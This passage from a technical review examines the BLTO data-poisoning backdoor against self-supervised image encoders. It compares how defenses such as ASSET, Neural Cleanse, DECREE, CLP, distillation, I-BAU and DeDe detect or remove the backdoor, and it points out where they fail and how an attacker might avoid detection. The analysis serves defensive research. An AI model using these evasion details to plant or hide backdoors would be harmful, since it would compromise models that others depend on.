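The published tests of BLTO use datasets of 50,000 to about 130,000 images, split evenly among categories. Web collections have millions or billions of images, and some subjects appear far more often than others. An attacker could hardly replace most of the existing pictures of a common subject like trucks. A rare subject like the nautilus would be easier to target because fewer clean images would counteract the poisoned ones, but it might also interest attackers less.

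The attacker also can't know in advance how many poisoned images will remain after the victim curates the data. The victim might remove near-duplicates, drop low-quality images or balance the subjects before training. If the attacker adds a triggered copy of a picture already in the collection, a duplicate filter could remove either version. Sun and colleagues always assume that all the poisoned images remain.

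The tests also mostly change one or two parts of the victim's setup at a time. A real attacker might guess the architecture, data and augmentations all wrong, take reference images from elsewhere, and add images instead of replacing them. Small losses from each wrong guess could add up, especially on data where the trigger has little effect on clean encoders. No published test of BLTO combines these conditions.

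## Which defenses reduce the attack?

Sun and colleagues tried seven defenses against BLTO on CIFAR-10. Only I-BAU lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by more than ten percentage points, and it also lowered clean accuracy by almost eleven points. The possible defenses depend on what the defender has. A defender can search the training data for poisoned images if it is available, or use the finished encoder alone to search for a trigger, remove suspicious parts of the network, or check incoming images. A trusted clean dataset also allows some retraining.

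| Defense | What the defender needs | Result against BLTO |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | Training data and some trusted images | Finds 5.39% of the poisoned images, wrongly flags 32.17% of the clean ones |
| Neural Cleanse | Encoder, classifier and clean images | Score of 1.34, alarm above 2 |
| SSL-Cleanse | Encoder and unlabeled images | Score of 1.56, alarm above 2 |
| DECREE | Encoder and unlabeled images | No alarm |
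| CLP | Encoder | ASR falls from 90.33% to 87.57%, accuracy from 90.97% to 85.12% |
| Distillation | Encoder and trusted images | ASR falls to 81.08%, accuracy to 89.52% |
| I-BAU | Encoder, classifier and trusted labeled images | ASR falls to 56.87%, accuracy to 80.26% |

The people who designed the attack also ran these tests. They followed the defenses' official code where it was public, but they used one small dataset and one target category. All seven defenses date from before 2024.

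### Searching the training data

ASSET trains a network to lower a loss on a small set of trusted images and raise the same loss on the suspicious dataset. Clean images in the suspicious dataset resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects should roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images have no trusted counterpart, so their loss should stay high. ASSET flags the images with a high loss.

Against BLTO, ASSET found about 27 of the 500 poisoned trucks and wrongly flagged about 15,900 of the 49,500 clean images. Flagging the same number of images at random would have found about 160 poisoned ones, so the poisoned trucks looked more ordinary than the average clean image by ASSET's measure. Deleting everything ASSET flagged would raise the poisoning rate from 1% to about 1.4%.

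(The table in the paper labels the second figure "FDR", which usually means the share of flagged images that are clean. ASSET would then have flagged only about 40 images, 13 of them clean. But the caption and the text both call it the false positive rate. Either way, ASSET missed about 95% of the poison.)

A defender can also search for the trigger itself. PatchSearch looks for small patches that change an image's features when pasted onto it. Chen and colleagues tested it against Noisy Alignment, which uses a patch. With a MoCo victim, PatchSearch removed 46.3% of the poisoned images, but fewer than 1% of the 38,710 images it removed were poisoned. The attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time afterward. BLTO has no patch to find, so this kind of search is even less suited to it.

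### Searching the finished encoder

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each category, it looks for the smallest mask and pattern that make the classifier assign all images to that category. If the system has a backdoor for trucks, a small patch should be enough for trucks, while the other categories need large masks. The anomaly index measures how unusual a mask of size m is:

index = |m − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

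where MAD is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 10. The alarm would then go off for a mask smaller than about 70 pixels. An index of 1.34 would correspond to a mask of about 80 pixels, which is small but not unusually so.

Neural Cleanse looks for one compact pattern that works on every image, but BLTO makes small changes across the whole image and adapts them to each one. Neural Cleanse also needs a list of possible categories, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) points out that users of a general-purpose encoder may not have one. In Sun and colleagues' test, the defender had a classifier for the right ten categories, including trucks, and Neural Cleanse still detected no backdoor.

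SSL-Cleanse needs no labels because it groups images by their features and searches for a trigger for each group. DECREE looks for a patch that gives many different images nearly the same features, and raises an alarm if the mask covers less than a tenth of the image. Sun and colleagues ran DECREE on encoders trained with SimCLR and BYOL. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) note in *DeDe* that DECREE only works for patch-like triggers, so its failure against BLTO was to be expected.

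CLP needs no data. It estimates how strongly each channel of the network could amplify a small change in its input, and removes channels that stand out from the rest of their layer by more than a threshold set by u. Sun and colleagues report results for u = 4 and also tried values from 0 to 5.5. At most settings that kept accuracy above 80%, the attack still succeeded most of the time. If the encoder processes the trigger through the same channels as ordinary image content, as the work on feature entanglement suggests, the backdoor may not depend on any small set of channels.

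### Retraining with trusted images

Distillation trains a new encoder to imitate the suspicious one on clean images only. Since these images don't contain the trigger, the new encoder should learn the useful features but not the old one's response to the trigger.

I-BAU instead trains the system to resist perturbations. It solves a nested problem of its own:

minimize over θ the maximum over δ of the average of L(x + δ, y; θ),

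where L is the classification loss, y the correct label, and δ a bounded change that is the same for all images. The inner search finds a change that causes as many errors as possible, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the change causes fewer errors. I-BAU's full title mentions an "implicit hypergradient", so the defense computes the kind of term that BLTO leaves out.

Sun and colleagues gave the defender the entire clean CIFAR-10 training set for both defenses. This was generous, because a defender with that much trusted data could discard the poisoned encoder and train a new one.

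Even that might not have helped much. In Chen and colleagues' tests, BLTO's trigger succeeded about 83% of the time on SimCLR encoders trained without poisoned data. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate after distillation was 81.08%. If the trigger works about as well on clean versions of Sun and colleagues' encoders, distillation may have removed the backdoor completely, leaving only the trigger's effect as an adversarial perturbation. This is a conjecture, because the two studies used different encoders. Testing it would require passing triggered images through a clean encoder and its distilled copy.

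Distillation worked much better against Noisy Alignment, whose pasted patch should have little effect on a clean encoder. Chen and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% with only 5%, 10% or 25% of the clean data, although clean accuracy fell significantly.

The same reasoning may explain why I-BAU did best against BLTO. It trains the model against perturbations in general, so it can weaken a trigger whether or not the trigger depends on poisoning. It is still a poor solution, because more than half of the triggered images were classified as trucks and the error rate on clean images rose from 9% to 20%.

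Removing the backdoor could help more on ImageNet-100, since the trigger succeeded only 9% to 31% of the time on clean encoders. Sun and colleagues did not test any of these defenses on that dataset.

Retraining the encoder on clean images alone is not enough. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* reports that its attack still succeeded 94.17% of the time on average after three epochs of fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images. That attack modifies a pretrained encoder directly, so a backdoor planted through data poisoning might be less persistent.

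### Checking images as they arrive

Some newer defenses leave the encoder alone and try to recognize triggered images when somebody submits them. DeDe trains a decoder h to rebuild an image x from its feature vector f(x) and a few visible patches. It then measures

error(x) = ‖x − h( f(x), patches of x )‖².

By default, DeDe's decoder receives 10% of each image during training but only 1% at test time, so it has to rely on the feature vector. For a CIFAR-10 image divided into 64 patches, this is about six patches in training and at most one at test time. If the encoder gives a triggered cat image the features of a truck, the decoder should produce something truck-like that doesn't match the cat. DeDe flags the image when the reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

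DeDe's main experiments cover five attacks, but not BLTO. CTRL and BadCLIP are the most similar to BLTO. Both use triggers that are hard to see, and BadCLIP, an attack on encoders trained with captions, also optimizes its trigger.

| Attack | Triggered images found | Clean images wrongly flagged | ASR without defense | ASR with DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 95.4% | 4.8% |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 98.3% | 30.5% |

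These results are better than ASSET's, which left the success rates at 49.3% and 97.4%. But half of the images in the detection test carried a trigger. If only 100 of 10,000 submitted images did, the rates for CTRL would give 87 correct alarms and about 1,270 false ones. The share of triggered images missed nearly matches the share of clean images flagged, which suggests that the threshold depended on the even split, and a defender wouldn't know the real split.

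Hou and colleagues also adjusted DeDe for CTRL. They gave the decoder more of each image and added random noise examples for unusual feature vectors, because CTRL's triggered images were far from all others in feature space. A defender who didn't know which attack to expect might not make these adjustments.

Chen and colleagues found that DeDe worked fairly well against Noisy Alignment on CIFAR-10 (AUC 0.87) but barely at all on ImageNet-100 (AUC 0.58). The AUC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher error than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. DeDe may therefore have trouble with larger images regardless of the trigger.

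In principle, DeDe should work against BLTO because it only needs a mismatch between an image and its features, whether poisoning or an adversarial perturbation caused it. BLTO's trigger appears in every visible patch, but each patch contains only a small part of it.

Two defenses also look for mismatches. *DEFUSE* (2026) rebuilds images from an encoder's features using public generative models such as Stable Diffusion, then compares the result with the input by meaning instead of pixel by pixel. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) checks whether a suspect encoder's features are compatible with those of an independently trained encoder. It reports better robustness against a broad set of attacks without losing performance on clean data.

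BLTO could be hard to detect with any defense that compares the encoder with a second one. If the trigger makes both encoders represent a cat as a truck, their outputs match and the defense detects nothing. This seems most likely when the second encoder was trained on images similar to the attacker's, as with the clean CIFAR-10 encoders in Chen and colleagues' tests. A large public encoder trained on other data might not represent the cat as a truck.

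### Separating the trigger from the target

A victim who controls training can also try to keep the encoder from learning to link the trigger to the target. Noisy Alignment depends on one random crop showing the trigger and another showing the target object. Chen and colleagues blocked this by requiring every crop to cover at least 80% of the image, or by turning off random cropping.

| Cropping | Clean accuracy | ASR of Noisy Alignment |
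|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| At least 80% of the image | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| No random cropping | 36.1% | 0.9% |

The defense stops the attack completely but makes the encoder much worse, because contrastive training relies on small crops to learn useful features. A lower minimum crop size might be enough, since any crop that covers more than half of a composite includes some of both its equal halves. Chen and colleagues report no results for minimums between the standard setting and 80%.

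Changing the victim's cropping probably wouldn't work against BLTO. The poisoned images are ordinary pictures of trucks with the trigger spread over the whole image, so almost any crop contains both the truck and part of the trigger. Larger crops would preserve more of the trigger and might make it easier to learn. Different cropping would also change the trigger's effect on clean encoders only to the extent that it leads them to learn different features.

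The victim would need an augmentation that destroys BLTO's faint trigger but leaves the truck recognizable to separate the trigger from its target. Blur does this to CTRL's trigger, but BLTO's search already includes blur. An augmentation the attacker didn't anticipate might work better, and the victim could keep it secret. It is an open question whether one exists that doesn't also harm accuracy.

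### Dense groups of triggered images

Dai and colleagues found that triggered images cluster densely, which could help a dataset's owner even when the attack itself often fails. But this clustering doesn't always appear. CTRL's triggered images didn't form a noticeably denser group on MoCo v2, where the attack also had no effect.

To use the attack as a watermark, the dataset's owner adds a trigger to a small share of the images before publishing them. If someone later offers an encoder that may have been trained on the dataset, the owner submits varied images with and without the trigger and computes Δ, which measures how much more alike the outputs are with the trigger. If Δ is significantly above a chosen threshold, the owner concludes that the developer used the dataset. The owner doesn't need access to the encoder's weights.

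For BLTO, Δ measured on the encoder's features was always higher for encoders trained on the marked dataset than for encoders trained with the same method on three other datasets:

| Training method | Marked CIFAR-10 | Highest Δ on other datasets | Marked ImageNet-100 | Highest Δ on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.217 | 0.119 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.032 |
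| BYOL | 0.132 | 0.044 | 0.227 | 0.107 |
| SimSiam | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.239 | 0.099 |

The owner usually doesn't know the training method, though, so they need one threshold that works for every method. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.06 would separate the two groups perfectly. On ImageNet-100, no threshold does, because a SimCLR encoder that never saw the marked images scored 0.119 and a MoCo v2 encoder that did see them scored 0.110. Dai and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.12. By the values in their table, an owner using 0.10 would wrongly accuse the developers of three of the twelve other encoders, and an owner using 0.12 would miss the MoCo v2 encoder.

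The comparison also lacks an encoder trained on the same dataset without the watermark. BLTO's trigger moves most images into the truck category on clean CIFAR-10 encoders, so it might produce a high Δ on such an encoder too. A developer who had collected the same pictures from their original sources could then face a false accusation.

A defender who suspects a backdoor can't apply this test directly, because it needs triggered images and only the attacker has the BLTO generator that makes them. Looking for dense groups in the training data wouldn't help much, since the poisoned images show trucks and clean truck images also lie close together. A batch of incoming images of different things with similar features would be suspicious, but an attacker could avoid this by submitting one image at a time.

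The defender could train a new generator against the suspect encoder to replace the missing one. The new generator might well find a faint pattern that makes the encoder treat cats as trucks, but on CIFAR-10 such patterns also work on clean encoders, so finding one wouldn't prove that the encoder had a backdoor.
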